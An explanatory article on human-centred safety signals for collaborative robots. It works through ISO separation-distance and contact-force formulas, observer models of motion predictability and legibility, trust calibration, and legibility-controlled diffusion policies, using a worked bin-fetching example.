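# Human-centred safety signals for robots: measuring predictability, preference alignment and trust in shared workspaces

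## What the signals measure and where they sit in robot safety

Human-centred safety is the part of robot safety that concerns whether people find a robot's behaviour predictable, understandable and trustworthy over repeated interaction. The older and better developed part concerns injury. ISO/TS 15066, a specification published by the international standards body ISO in 2016, gives engineers detailed guidance on how fast an arm may move near a person and how hard it may press on one. Engineers have much less guidance for cases where the arm stays within every limit but the person beside it still flinches, objects or stops paying attention. One response is to measure those reactions and what provokes them. A signal is a quantity that software computes during or after the interaction and that a designer takes as evidence of predictability, preference alignment or trust. The monitor is the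 software that computes the signals and passes them on, and it runs separately from the software that chooses the robot's actions.

Suppose a robot arm fetches parts from one of two bins, A and B, and hands them to a worker at a bench. One morning the order changes while the arm is halfway to bin A, and it swings across to bin B. The worker jerks back, even though the arm stays within its speed limits and well away from the worker. On another day the arm carries a part past the worker on the shortest path at full permitted speed. The worker knows exactly where it is going but dislikes how close and fast it passes, and would gladly wait another second per part for it to keep farther away. After some months of smooth handovers, the worker no longer looks up when the arm arrives, although the gripper still occasionally drops a part.

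Limits on speed, distance or force catch none of these problems. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) describe all three: abrupt replanning that violates expectations even when the task goes well, close and rapid approaches that can trigger an involuntary startle, and users who overtrust a robot after many routine handovers. They consider overtrust the most important of the three, and one that single-session studies cannot detect. These failures can also injure people, since someone who jerks away from the arm may hit something else, and someone who has stopped watching is not ready when a part falls.

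### The physical layer that has to exist first

Two methods protect the worker from physical injury. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm before it can collide with the person. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle enough not to injure them.

The first method rests on the protective separation distance, which *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* defines as the smallest gap that still leaves the robot room to stop before a collision. The formula from ISO/TS 15066, which *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out term by term, is a plain sum:

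$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $S_h$ is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes, $S_r$ is the distance the robot covers before its brakes act, and $S_s$ is its braking distance. $C$ allows for how far a part of the body can intrude before the sensor detects it. The two $Z$ terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

For the bench, we assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s, the system reacts in 0.1 s, and the arm moves at 1 m/s and takes 0.3 s and 0.15 m to stop. We combine $C$ and the two $Z$ terms into a margin of 0.2 m.

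| Contribution | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the arm reacts and brakes | 1.6 × 0.40 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.40 m |
| Arm moves before the brakes act | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Arm moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| Margin | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective distance | 1.09 m | 0.69 m |

Halving the speed at the same deceleration halves the braking time and cuts the braking distance to a quarter. Most of the distance saved still comes from the person having 0.15 s less to walk.

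The 1.6 m/s figure is a convention from ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards, which sets 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand (*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, 2026). At the reaching speed, the bench needs a protective distance of 1.25 m. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* uses 0.8 m/s, on the grounds that the workspace is small, which would reduce the bench's distance to 0.77 m. Judging a protective distance therefore requires first knowing what the integrator assumed about the person.

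The rule is still in the current standard. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 and finds that the distance formulas moved from the 2016 specification into Annex L of the new Part 2. That annex is normative (ISO, 2025), so anyone who claims conformity must follow it. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition has been a harmonised standard in the European Union since September 2026.

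In operation the calculation runs the other way: a sensor supplies the distance and the controller works out the permitted speed. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the classical formula, which with distance $d$, deceleration $a$, reaction time $T_r$, walking speed $v_h$ and margin $M$ reads

$$v_{max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2a(d - M)} - aT_r - v_h$$

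At the bench this allows 1 m/s at 1.09 m, 0.25 m/s at about 0.51 m, and no motion at 0.36 m. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells that use a coarser version, in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm runs at full speed while both fields are clear, slows linearly as a person crosses the warning field, and stops when the person enters the protective field.

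A permitted speed of zero at 0.36 m rules out a handover, because hand and gripper have to meet. Within that distance, the cell needs contact limits. Separate limits apply to quasi-static contact, where the arm clamps a body part that cannot escape, and transient contact, where the body part can recoil. Hartmann and colleagues report that Annex M of the 2025 edition keeps the older limits on pressure and force for 29 body regions. The annex is not binding, but the binding text refers to it and requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures. IBF Solutions notes that pressure limits matter most for sharp edges and force limits for broad surfaces.

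A contact limit becomes a speed limit through the energy of the collision. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) treats the body region as a spring of stiffness $k$ with a maximum force $F_{max}$. The kinetic energy of the impact must not exceed what the spring absorbs at that force, so

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 \le \frac{F_{max}^2}{2k}, \qquad v_{max} = \frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_r m_h}{m_r + m_h}$$

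where $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body region. Suppose the contact tests at the bench permit 0.25 m/s. The arm then slows under the distance rule until it is about half a metre away, and covers the rest under the contact limit.

The close pass is permissible by this calculation because the arm, moving at 1 m/s and 1.10 m from the worker, is a centimetre farther away than required. Neither rule refers to what the worker expects or wants.

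The way a controller keeps a robot arm away from a person can make the arm harder to anticipate. Parma and colleagues ran three controllers through 15,000 seconds of simulated pick-and-place work beside recorded human movement. The standard controller, which can only slow the arm along a fixed path, completed 41 laps. The second could swerve freely around the person and completed 994 laps, but it strayed far from its route. The third could slow and swerve, with a limit on how far it could stray. Its mean deviation was 63% lower than the second controller's in simulation and about half as large on a real arm. Parma and colleagues list operator confusion among the risks of unconstrained swerving, but the second controller would still look like a large improvement over the standard one if judged only on separation and throughput.

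### Robots outside the cell

The 2025 ISO standard covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, where the people near the robot are working adults. It does not cover consumer products, service robots open to the public, or the mobility hazards of robots mounted on mobile platforms.

Robots are already at work beyond those bounds. Pagliarani and colleagues say that more than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have operated in private homes, and they name Tesla, Figure, Sunday Robotics and 1X as companies developing robots for human environments. A humanoid might do much more damage than a vacuum cleaner. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure alleged that the company's robots could produce more than twice the impact force needed to fracture an adult skull.

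Even in industry, the distance rule is hard to apply to a humanoid. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a deployment behind a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it. The robot's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride, and the robot may itself walk towards the curtain. The study therefore gives its separation distance as a worst-case bound and does not claim certification. When physical safeguards are this hard to specify and bystanders may be untrained visitors, safety depends a good deal on whether people can anticipate what the robot will do and judge what it is capable of.

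### Terms

Several of the words in this field have everyday meanings that overlap. They need separating, because each calls for different evidence.

| Term | Meaning | At the bench |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | How well the motion matches what a person expects when the person knows the goal | A screen shows "bin A" and the arm takes the path the worker would have guessed |
| Legibility | How early and how clearly the motion reveals a goal the person does not yet know | With the screen off, the worker can tell A from B early in the reach |
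| Preference alignment | How closely the trade-offs the robot acts on match those the person wants | The planner gives up a second per part for clearance, as the worker would |
| Trust | A person's willingness to depend on the robot when something is at stake; a state of the person | The worker is willing to take a part without checking the grip |
| Trustworthiness | How far the robot deserves such dependence in a given setting; a property of the robot | The gripper holds this kind of part reliably at this speed |
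| Reliance | What people do with their trust | The worker looks away and lets the arm proceed |
| Perceived safety | How safe a person feels near the robot, whatever the physical risk | The worker feels uneasy about the pass at 1.10 m |

Predictability and legibility can conflict. If the arm bows out widely to the left on its way to bin A, an onlooker learns early that it is not going to B, but a worker who already knew the goal sees a detour. Pagliarani and colleagues make the same point about exaggerated motion in general, and they treat both properties as quantities that can be computed from a model of the observer's expectations. A monitor therefore has to record whether the worker already knew the goal in order to score the motion.

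Trust is a person's view of the robot, while trustworthiness is a property of the robot itself. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) points out that trust also depends on the person and the context, so neither can be inferred from the other. Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and the robot's actual reliability. Overtrust means depending on the robot more than its record justifies, and undertrust means depending on it less. The worker who no longer looks up may be overtrusting the gripper, but looking away is also sensible beside a reliable machine, and only the gripper's record of dropped parts can show which is the case.

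Reliance needs its own term because people do not always act on the opinions they report. Pagliarani and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants carried out irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot, even though they rated it less reliable and less trustworthy. Detecting both their reliance and their doubt requires a log of their actions as well as a questionnaire.

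Every signal therefore needs a reference measure, which is a questionnaire, rating, choice or observed act that its builder uses to train and check the signal. One candidate is the override, in which a person stops, corrects or takes over from the robot. Overrides are easy to log but hard to interpret, because the worker who presses stop during the close pass may be surprised, object to the distance, or doubt that the arm will hold its course.

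### A monitor and two gates

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes including these three kinds of signal in a robot's safety system. The paper divides safety into three parts for robots that run on foundation models, large networks whose broad training lets a robot follow open-ended instructions. Action safety covers physical limits such as collision margins, joint limits and contact forces. Decision safety covers whether an action makes sense in its context. For example, putting a soft toy on a hot stove is unsafe even if the robot does it gently. Human-centred safety covers whether people perceive the robot's behaviour as predictable, understandable and trustworthy over sustained interaction.

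The distance and force rules at the bench belong to action safety. Fetching a cracked part because the instruction was ambiguous would be a failure of decision safety. The sudden replan, the close pass and the unwatched gripper fall under human-centred safety. Kim and colleagues argue that no single mechanism covers all three, since a filter on motor commands cannot detect a bad plan and a language model that judges plans is too slow to stop an arm in time.

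The proposed design has two layers outside the robot's own decision software. A monitoring layer reads the outputs of perception, planning and control and estimates the risk. An intervention layer uses these estimates to decide when to intervene, where an intervention is any change the system makes to the robot's behaviour, from slowing down to stopping. It acts at two points, the decision gate and the action gate. The decision gate checks a plan before it starts and can reject it, then request a new plan or have the robot ask the user a question. The action gate limits the motion commands while the robot carries them out. Every plan and command must pass through the gates. The monitor should not share parameters or training objectives with the models it checks, so that they are less likely to make the same mistake.

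This position paper is far more specific about some signals than others. It points to established control methods for action safety, and to language models as judges and conformal prediction, a statistical method for reliably bounding a model's uncertainty, for decision safety. For human-centred safety, the main text says that the monitor watches "predictability, preference alignment, and trust-related indicators", but it does not specify how to compute any of them. In one example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks in, and the monitor accounts for the danger of burns by widening the keep-out zone from the 0.3 m needed for collision alone to 1.0 m, which the action gate can enforce. The paper gives no comparable way to turn a worker's surprise, or a worker's failure to keep watching the robot, into a limit that the gate can enforce.

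The three signals also need different inputs, which makes it harder to measure them all with one monitor fed by the robot's own software. Software can score the predictability of a planned path before the arm moves if it has a model of what the worker expects. Preferences show in what the worker chooses, corrects or complains about. Trust builds over many handovers, and evidence of it has to come from the worker, either from their answers to questions or from their gaze, movement and overrides. A robot that senses people only well enough to keep its distance will not have that evidence.

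Kim and colleagues concede two weaknesses in their approach. If the monitor itself runs on a foundation model, it may share training data with the model it checks and fail on the same cases. Large models also take time to reason, so the action gate may have to slow the arm while the decision gate is still working. Their suggestion that trust estimates could set the action gate's limits raises a further difficulty. At the bench, high trust must never shrink the 1.09 m distance, which depends on speeds and braking, and a worker's confidence changes neither. A trust estimate can safely be used only to make the arm more cautious.

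Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, divide the risks differently, into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors. They put the human perception of safety under misalignment, meaning behaviour that violates the values of the people affected, even when the user means well. They argue that a robot that never creates a physical or contextual hazard can still feel unsafe because people cannot predict its response to a command or because its internal workings are opaque. Unwelcome motion, such as the close pass at the bench, also falls under misalignment. They call this action misalignment: the plan is right but the execution violates human preferences, as when a robot picks up a bag of chips as intended but crushes the contents.

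The heading these signals are placed under affects who has to fix the problem. Kim and colleagues treat human-centred safety as something to monitor and enforce from outside while the robot runs. Sinha and colleagues also want guardrails during operation, but they ask whether training could make the model itself produce legible and predictable motion, which would leave fewer problems for the monitor to catch. Pagliarani and colleagues use the word "safety" only for physical harm and list intelligible behaviour and accurate expectations alongside it as separate conditions of trustworthiness. Their usage prevents anyone from mistaking a good predictability score for evidence that a robot arm will not injure people.

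The sudden replan and the close pass fit well under misalignment, because the worker's discomfort points to something wrong with the motion. The unwatched gripper fits less well, because that worker feels safe. A monitor that scored the robot only on perceived safety would record the months of inattention as a success, so it would also need the count of dropped parts to catch the problem.

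## Measuring whether people can predict the robot's motion

The usual model of what the worker expects comes from *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013). In this model, the observer assumes that the robot moves efficiently. An observer who knows the goal expects an efficient path to it, and one who does not know the goal infers the goal for which the motion so far would be a sensible start. Psychologists call this assumption the principle of rational action. Some of the evidence for it comes from infants, who show surprise when an action does not fit its goal.

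### The observer model

Let $C[\xi]$ be the cost of a path $\xi$, for example its length. The observer expects the cheapest path to the goal $G$ but would not be astonished by one that costs slightly more, so the likelihood falls off exponentially with cost:

$$P(\xi \mid G) \propto e^{-\beta C[\xi]}$$

The constant $\beta$, often called rationality, sets how quickly the probability the observer assigns to a path falls as the path becomes less efficient. At zero, the observer considers every path equally likely. At a high value, any path other than the most efficient one surprises the observer.

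Getting from the motion back to the goal takes Bayes' rule, and Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the full derivation. Suppose the arm has moved from its start $S$ to a point $Q$. Of all the paths from $S$ to $G$, weighted by likelihood, a certain share begins with exactly this motion. That share is the probability of the motion given $G$. Adding up every possible path is impractical, so they approximate each sum by a term for its cheapest path. If $V_G(Q)$ is the cost of the cheapest path from $Q$ to $G$, the result is

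$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P(G)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta\,(C[\xi_{S\to Q}] + V_G(Q) - V_G(S))\big)$$

where $P(G)$ is the observer's prior belief and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The inner bracket is the extra cost of reaching $G$ by way of the observed motion, and it stays at zero as long as the arm is on the best path to $G$.

The cost of the path so far, $C[\xi_{S\to Q}]$, is the same for every goal and cancels. The inference therefore depends only on where the arm started and where it is now. An arm that wandered before reaching $Q$ produces the same belief as one that moved there directly, though a person would be unlikely to react to both in the same way.

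Pagliarani and colleagues turn the two directions of inference into two scores. For a path of $N$ steps that takes time $T$ to reach its true goal $g^*$,

$$M_{pred} = \frac{1}{N}\log P(\xi \mid g^*), \qquad M_{leg} = \frac{\int_0^T w(t)\,P(g^* \mid \xi_{0\to t})\,dt}{\int_0^T w(t)\,dt}$$

Predictability is the log-likelihood of the whole path given the goal, averaged over the path's steps. Legibility is the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal, averaged over the motion with a weight $w(t)$ that decreases with time. The early part counts for more because the observer can eventually tell the goal of any motion.

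### Three reaches to bin B

In this example, the gripper starts at (0, 0) on the bench, with bin A at (−0.15, 0.6) and bin B at (0.15, 0.6), all in metres. The cost is path length, $\beta$ is 20 per metre, and the bins have equal priors. The arm can go straight to B, bow out to the right through (0.2, 0.3), or repeat the sudden replan by heading for A until it is halfway there and then swinging across to B.

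Halfway along the straight path, the gripper is at (0.075, 0.3), 0.309 m from B and 0.375 m from A. This point is on the direct route to B, but passing through it makes the route to A 0.066 m longer, so the observer gives B a probability of $1/(1+e^{-20 \times 0.066})$, or 0.79. At (0.2, 0.3) on the bowed path, the distances to B and A are 0.304 m and 0.461 m, and the probability rises to 0.96.

| | Straight | Bowed right | Towards A, then B |
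|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | 0.618 m | 0.665 m | 0.684 m |
| Likelihood relative to the straight path, goal B known | 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Probability of B when the gripper is 0.3 m out | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| Legibility score, constant speed, weight falling linearly to zero | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The bowed path is 0.046 m longer than the straight one, which makes it less predictable: its likelihood falls to $e^{-20 \times 0.046}$, about 0.40 of the straight path's. It is also more legible, because the observer becomes 90% sure of B after 0.28 m of travel instead of 0.41 m. At 0.25 m/s, the speed that the contact limit allows close to the worker, the observer is sure about half a second sooner, and the detour takes an extra 0.18 s. Whether the trade is worth making depends on what the worker does with the information. If a screen has already shown "bin B", the detour adds time without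 giving the worker any new information.

The last column shows that a monitor can easily miss the replan if it scores the motion against bin B. The swerve that made the worker jerk back then scores as only somewhat less predictable than the helpful detour. The worker believed the arm was going to A, and when the motion is scored against A, its likelihood has dropped to 0.0007 of the straight path's by the time the gripper reaches B. The monitor has to score motion against the goal the worker had been given at the time, which requires logging what the screen showed and when it changed.

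Averaging over steps can also hide a swerve, since one second of violent motion barely changes the mean of an otherwise ordinary minute. Pagliarani and colleagues want evaluators to report rare and extreme behaviour separately, because a single unexplained lunge may matter more than many normal trials. The simplest way for a monitor to do this is to record the lowest score of any short stretch of the path alongside the mean.

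These numbers all depend on $\beta$. At 5 per metre, the observer assigns B a probability of only 0.58 on the straight path and 0.69 on the bowed one, compared with 0.93 and 0.998 at 40 per metre. Finding the right value requires data from people.

### How the model fared with people

The 2013 experiment showed videos to 432 people recruited online. In each video, a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reached for one of two objects that stood close together. Each of these characters had one path that scored better on predictability and one that scored better on legibility. In the predictability half, people knew the goal and drew the path they expected, then watched the video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched their expectation. In the legibility half, they stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

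The results supported the theory, but only weakly. Dragan and Srinivasa report that the predictable paths matched expectations better than the legible ones by 0.8 points. On a measure that gives more points for earlier correct answers and none for wrong ones, the legible paths scored 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. Both differences were statistically significant, but the type of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in either measure.

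HERB was the exception, because people found its legible path at least as expected as its direct one. The researchers then asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was too big to get past the other object without knocking it over. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The formula for inferring goals may be sound, but it depends on a cost function that the programmer assumes, and for a real robot arm that function differed from each person's expectations in a different way.

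A further experiment in *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) tested how far a robot can exaggerate its motion. It capped the path's cost because, with two goals, an optimiser can always raise the legibility score by pushing the path farther out. Across 297 usable responses, people found the motion more legible as the cap rose to 40, but legibility then levelled off up to the highest cap of 320. In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of a path. They were less confident about the goal at 320 than at 40, and much more likely to think that the robot was going for neither object. The model's list of goals doesn't include this possibility, but a monitor could add an "other" goal with a small prior, so that very odd motion lowers the legibility score instead of raising it.

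*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, had 18 people fill tea orders beside a real robot, rather than watch videos as the previous participants did. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups and the person collected ingredients to match, so it helped to work out early which cup the robot was reaching for. Everyone worked with three kinds of motion: legible, predictable, and "functional", which came from a planner that only avoids collisions. All three took the same time to reach the cup.

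When the cups stood close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. There was no difference when the cups were far apart. Total task time did not fall significantly, partly because some people who had guessed early looked back at the robot to check. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion. Functional motion did far worse than either, but the researchers had deliberately picked its least legible examples, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about ordinary planners.

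The ratings from this study suggest that a predictability questionnaire given after a shift may measure how smoothly the shift went instead. People tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the direct motion, and their ratings of legibility and predictability correlated at 0.91. Dragan and colleagues think that people rationalised, deciding that they would have expected the motion because it had been easy to work with. When 16 other people had to picture the motion first and had no goal to guess, they chose the direct motion as the better match about 70% of the time.

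### Rival scores, viewing angle and clutter

Other researchers have proposed their own legibility scores. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) compared ten of them with people's guesses. The researchers designed the robot's paths by hand so that no score would be tested on motion generated to maximise it. In the first scenario, 640 people watched videos of a real arm that stopped after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a path, and guessed which object it was heading for. The correlations between scores and correct guesses were around 0.5 in absolute value.

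Even that result may overstate how well the scores work. People guess better as they see more of the path, so any quantity that grows along the path will correlate with the accuracy of their guesses. Elapsed time alone would have done reasonably well. Several scores subtract path length to keep the motion short, and these correlated negatively with accuracy because the penalty grew as people's guesses improved. A builder who wants short, legible paths should check the legibility term separately from the length penalty.

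The second scenario showed two simulated paths from three camera angles to 102 people. The viewing angle changed how well people guessed, but most of the scores don't account for where the observer stands. Dragan et al.'s score correlated negatively here because it ranked the straight path as more legible and people disagreed. With only two paths, that result rests on a single comparison. The effect of viewing angle matters more for the bench, because a worker who watches the reach from the side sees hardly any of the bow that lifted the probability to 0.96. From there, the arm bows towards or away from them. A monitor should therefore compute the score from the path as seen from the worker's position.

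Most experiments also use very few objects. In *Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024), 40 people watched real Baxter robots reach for one of 5 well-spaced objects or one of 20 crowded ones. The robot paused partway and people ranked their guesses about its target. They did much worse in clutter with both planners tested, including one built on the score that had done best overall in the comparison by Wallkotter and colleagues. Some of the drop is expected, because a random guess is right 20% of the time with 5 objects and 5% of the time with 20. Of the two planners, the one that steered around the other objects did better in clutter but no better with the well-spaced objects.

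The bench example shows why clutter is so damaging. If a bin C is added at (0.45, 0.6), as far to the right of B as A is to the left, the observer gives B a probability of 0.58 halfway along the straight path. At (0.2, 0.3) on the bowed path, B gets only 0.28 and C gets 0.70, because the bow that ruled out A now makes C the likelier goal. Dragan and Srinivasa noted that the most legible path to a goal in the middle is the direct one. A score that leaves out a bin can therefore favour a path that misleads the worker, so the list of possible goals has to contain everything the worker might think the arm could reach for.

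### Demonstrations and overrides in place of an assumed cost

Dragan and Srinivasa suggested two ways to bring a robot's motion and a worker's expectations closer together when nobody knows what cost function the worker expects the robot to follow. The robot could infer the function from demonstrations, or people could learn how the robot moves by watching it. In their early tests, watching helped when the motion was fairly natural, but much less when it was not.

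Pagliarani and colleagues develop the idea of demonstrations, in which people show the motion they would choose or endorse for each goal and situation. A statistical model fitted to these examples replaces $P(\xi \mid G)$ in both scores, so nobody has to write a cost function by hand. One way to fit the model is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the cost function that best explains the demonstrations.

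Full demonstrations are expensive, and a person may be unable to steer a robot arm through the motion they have in mind. So Pagliarani and colleagues add evidence from ordinary work. Each time the arm moves, the log records the path and whether anyone overrode it. From this, a second model estimates the probability $q(\xi)$ that a path goes through without an override, and the product of the two models gives the refined expectation:

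$$P_{new}(\xi \mid G) \propto P_{demo}(\xi \mid G)\; q(\text{no override} \mid \xi, G)$$

If the demonstrations at the bench reproduce the earlier ratio, the bowed path is 0.40 times as likely as the straight one. If workers then let 98% of bowed reaches proceed but only 70% of straight ones, the ratio rises to 0.40 × 0.98 / 0.70 = 0.56, and the bowed path scores as less surprising than before.

This takes a lot of data. The demonstrations have to match the goal and the situation, so even two bins and three possible worker positions require six sets. The override model needs examples of paths that people stopped as well as paths they allowed, and stops are rare. If workers override one reach in a hundred, a thousand reaches yield ten overrides, which is very little data for learning what kinds of path people reject. Corrected motions help because a worker who guides the arm onto a better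 path also supplies a new demonstration.

Pagliarani and colleagues propose the method without an experiment, and they call both versions of the estimate proxies. They want builders to test both on new people and in new conditions, comparing them with questionnaires on predictability and surprise and with what people actually anticipate. Caution is also warranted because the motion a person would choose sometimes differs from the one they expect from a robot, as shown by the people who pictured HERB moving one joint at a time. Another reason is that overrides have several causes. The workers may have stopped the straight reaches because these passed too close to their hands, in which case the refined score would include a preference about clearance as if it were predictability.

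Overestimating predictability is more dangerous than underestimating it. A worker who has stopped watching the arm will not override its reaches, so the model counts them all as accepted, and the predictability score rises as attention falls. Builders can avoid this by counting a reach as accepted only when there is evidence that the worker was looking.

### Jerk and curvature as substitutes

A monitor can compute smoothness from the robot's own joint data, without any model of the observer. The usual measure is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, squared and summed over the motion. Curvature measures how sharply the path bends. Both are objective and take little computation, but neither directly measures whether people can predict the motion.

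Jerk and curvature don't take the robot's goal into account. A straight, smooth reach to bin A and its mirror image to bin B have identical jerk and zero curvature, so neither measure can show whether the robot went to the bin the worker expected. Curvature does rise with surprise when the worker knows the goal and nothing is in the way. With two bins, though, the more curved path is the more legible one, because its bow makes the goal easier to recognise. When there is an obstacle, people expect the robot to curve around it, and a straight path would alarm them.

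Smoothness on its own has shown little effect on how people judge a robot. In *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving*, Schulz, Holthaus and colleagues (2019) had 38 people tidy up cups in a real house with a mobile robot. The robot changed speed at a constant rate in half of the runs and eased in and out, as animated characters do, in the other half. Ratings of safety, intelligence, likeability, animacy and human likeness did not differ significantly, with perceived safety at 3.93 and 3.98 out of 5. Participants were told that the study was about handing over objects, so few were probably attending to the acceleration. Smoother motion has not consistently raised trust either, as a later section describes.

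Very rough motion can confuse or surprise people. When Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues asked for comments, people overwhelmingly wanted smoother motion and said that sharp turns confused them. Many also disliked the sudden stops, though these were part of the experiment. Pagliarani and colleagues list both jitter and abrupt replanning as sources of surprise. Jerk is therefore useful for detecting faults. A spike in jerk will often mark a sudden replan, and a monitor can flag it for comparison with what the worker had been told. Low jerk shows only that the arm moved smoothly, and it may still have moved to the wrong bin.

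### Checking directly with people

Every score so far needs checking against people, and a few simple procedures cover most of it.

To measure predictability, researchers can tell the worker the goal and ask where the arm will go. The worker has to answer before the arm moves, as the tea study showed. The worker can draw the path or point to where the gripper will be after a second, and the anticipation error is the distance between that answer and the real path.

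To measure legibility, researchers can let people stop the arm when they think they know its goal, or stop the arm at a fixed point and ask people what the goal is. Letting people choose when to stop gives a time as well as an answer, but hasty and careful people produce different results for the same motion. This method can also miss confusion in the middle of a path. In Dragan and Srinivasa's test of extremely exaggerated motion, most people answered at once or waited until the end, and the doubt in between appeared only when the researchers fixed the stopping point. Results from fixed stops are easier to compare, and Wallkotter and colleagues call the share of correct answers at each stop the human baseline.

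A builder can also use that share to set $\beta$. Suppose that 65 of 100 workers correctly name B when the arm stops halfway along the straight path. For the model's probability to match that share, $\beta$ must be $\ln(0.65/0.35)/0.066$, or about 9.4 per metre, which is less than half the value assumed above. With this $\beta$, the model predicts 81% correct answers at (0.2, 0.3) on the bowed path. A builder should test that prediction with a second group of workers before relying on the score for untested paths.

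A small sample cannot reliably show which of two paths is easier to predict. If the true rates of correct prediction were 79% for the straight path and 96% for the bowed one, twenty workers would give about 16 and 19 right answers, and chance could easily produce or erase a gap of that size. Estimating a rate near 79% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 independent answers. A workplace with a dozen operators can collect that many only by asking each of them many times, and by then they will have learned how the robot tends to move. That is acceptable for a monitor that serves those same operators, but the results will overstate how well a visitor can predict the arm's motion.

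Surprise ratings are quicker to collect. The questionnaire in the tea study asked people whether the reaching motion was surprising, whether it matched what they would have expected for that cup, and whether they could have anticipated it if they had known the cup beforehand. Answers to the three questions agreed well with each other, but all three are open to the rationalising described above. Schulz and colleagues describe a less direct measure from another experiment, in which people clicked through still frames of a moving robot at their own pace. The longer they spent on a frame, the harder the motion presumably was to follow. They spent longest on frames where the robot was slowing down. This is a laboratory method, but unlike a rating at the end of a shift, it can show which part of the motion was hard to follow.

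In regular operation, a monitor may be able to observe only people's behaviour. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest tracking corrections, overrides and protective withdrawal (pulling back, as the worker did during the replan). These show that something went wrong, but distinguishing surprise from dislike requires either asking the person or using a goal log and a predictability score.

### Policies that learn their motion

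Most of this work assumes a planner that is given a goal and minimises a cost function. Many newer robots instead run a learned policy, a network that turns observations directly into movements. One common kind, a diffusion policy, starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a sequence of actions remains that resembles its training demonstrations. It has no explicit cost function to adjust, so researchers have looked for other ways to make its motion legible.

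In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) built a robot policy with adjustable legibility. They generated curves of many shapes, ranked them by a legibility score, and trained a diffusion model to generate a path for any requested rank, from deliberately ambiguous to highly legible. A second model turns the path into actions. In simulated reaches to one of two blocks, measured legibility rose steadily with the requested legibility. At the most legible setting, the policy matched an earlier system that produces only maximally legible motion.

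A robot that always exaggerates its motion to show its goal wastes time when the goal is obvious. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method for switching between a legible style and an efficient one. The method adds two small networks to a frozen, trained policy, one trained on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. Before the robot moves, the software draws an ellipse around the route to the target. If another object lies inside the ellipse, the software treats the scene as ambiguous and selects the legible style.

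| Block-reaching task, scores scaled to the training data | Separation from the wrong block, ambiguous scene | Efficiency, ambiguous scene | Efficiency, clear scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Always legible | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Switches by scene | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

All the policies reached the target more than 98% of the time. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues also ran theirs on a real arm, where generating a motion took about five seconds. That would be slow for a bench where the order can change mid-reach.

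No human observer took part in either study. "Separation" in the table is the distance to the wrong block, with early moments weighted more heavily. Shi and colleagues also use that measure, along with a probability computed from position alone, which ignores where the arm started. The demonstrations were computer-generated curves, so they contain no information about what people expect. The policies clearly raise these scores, but Wallkotter and colleagues found that simple geometric scores of this kind agreed only moderately with human guesses. With a third bin, moving away from one wrong goal can also bring the arm closer to another. Until someone tests these policies with human observers, a builder should treat the style setting as a way of shaping motion and measure legibility separately.

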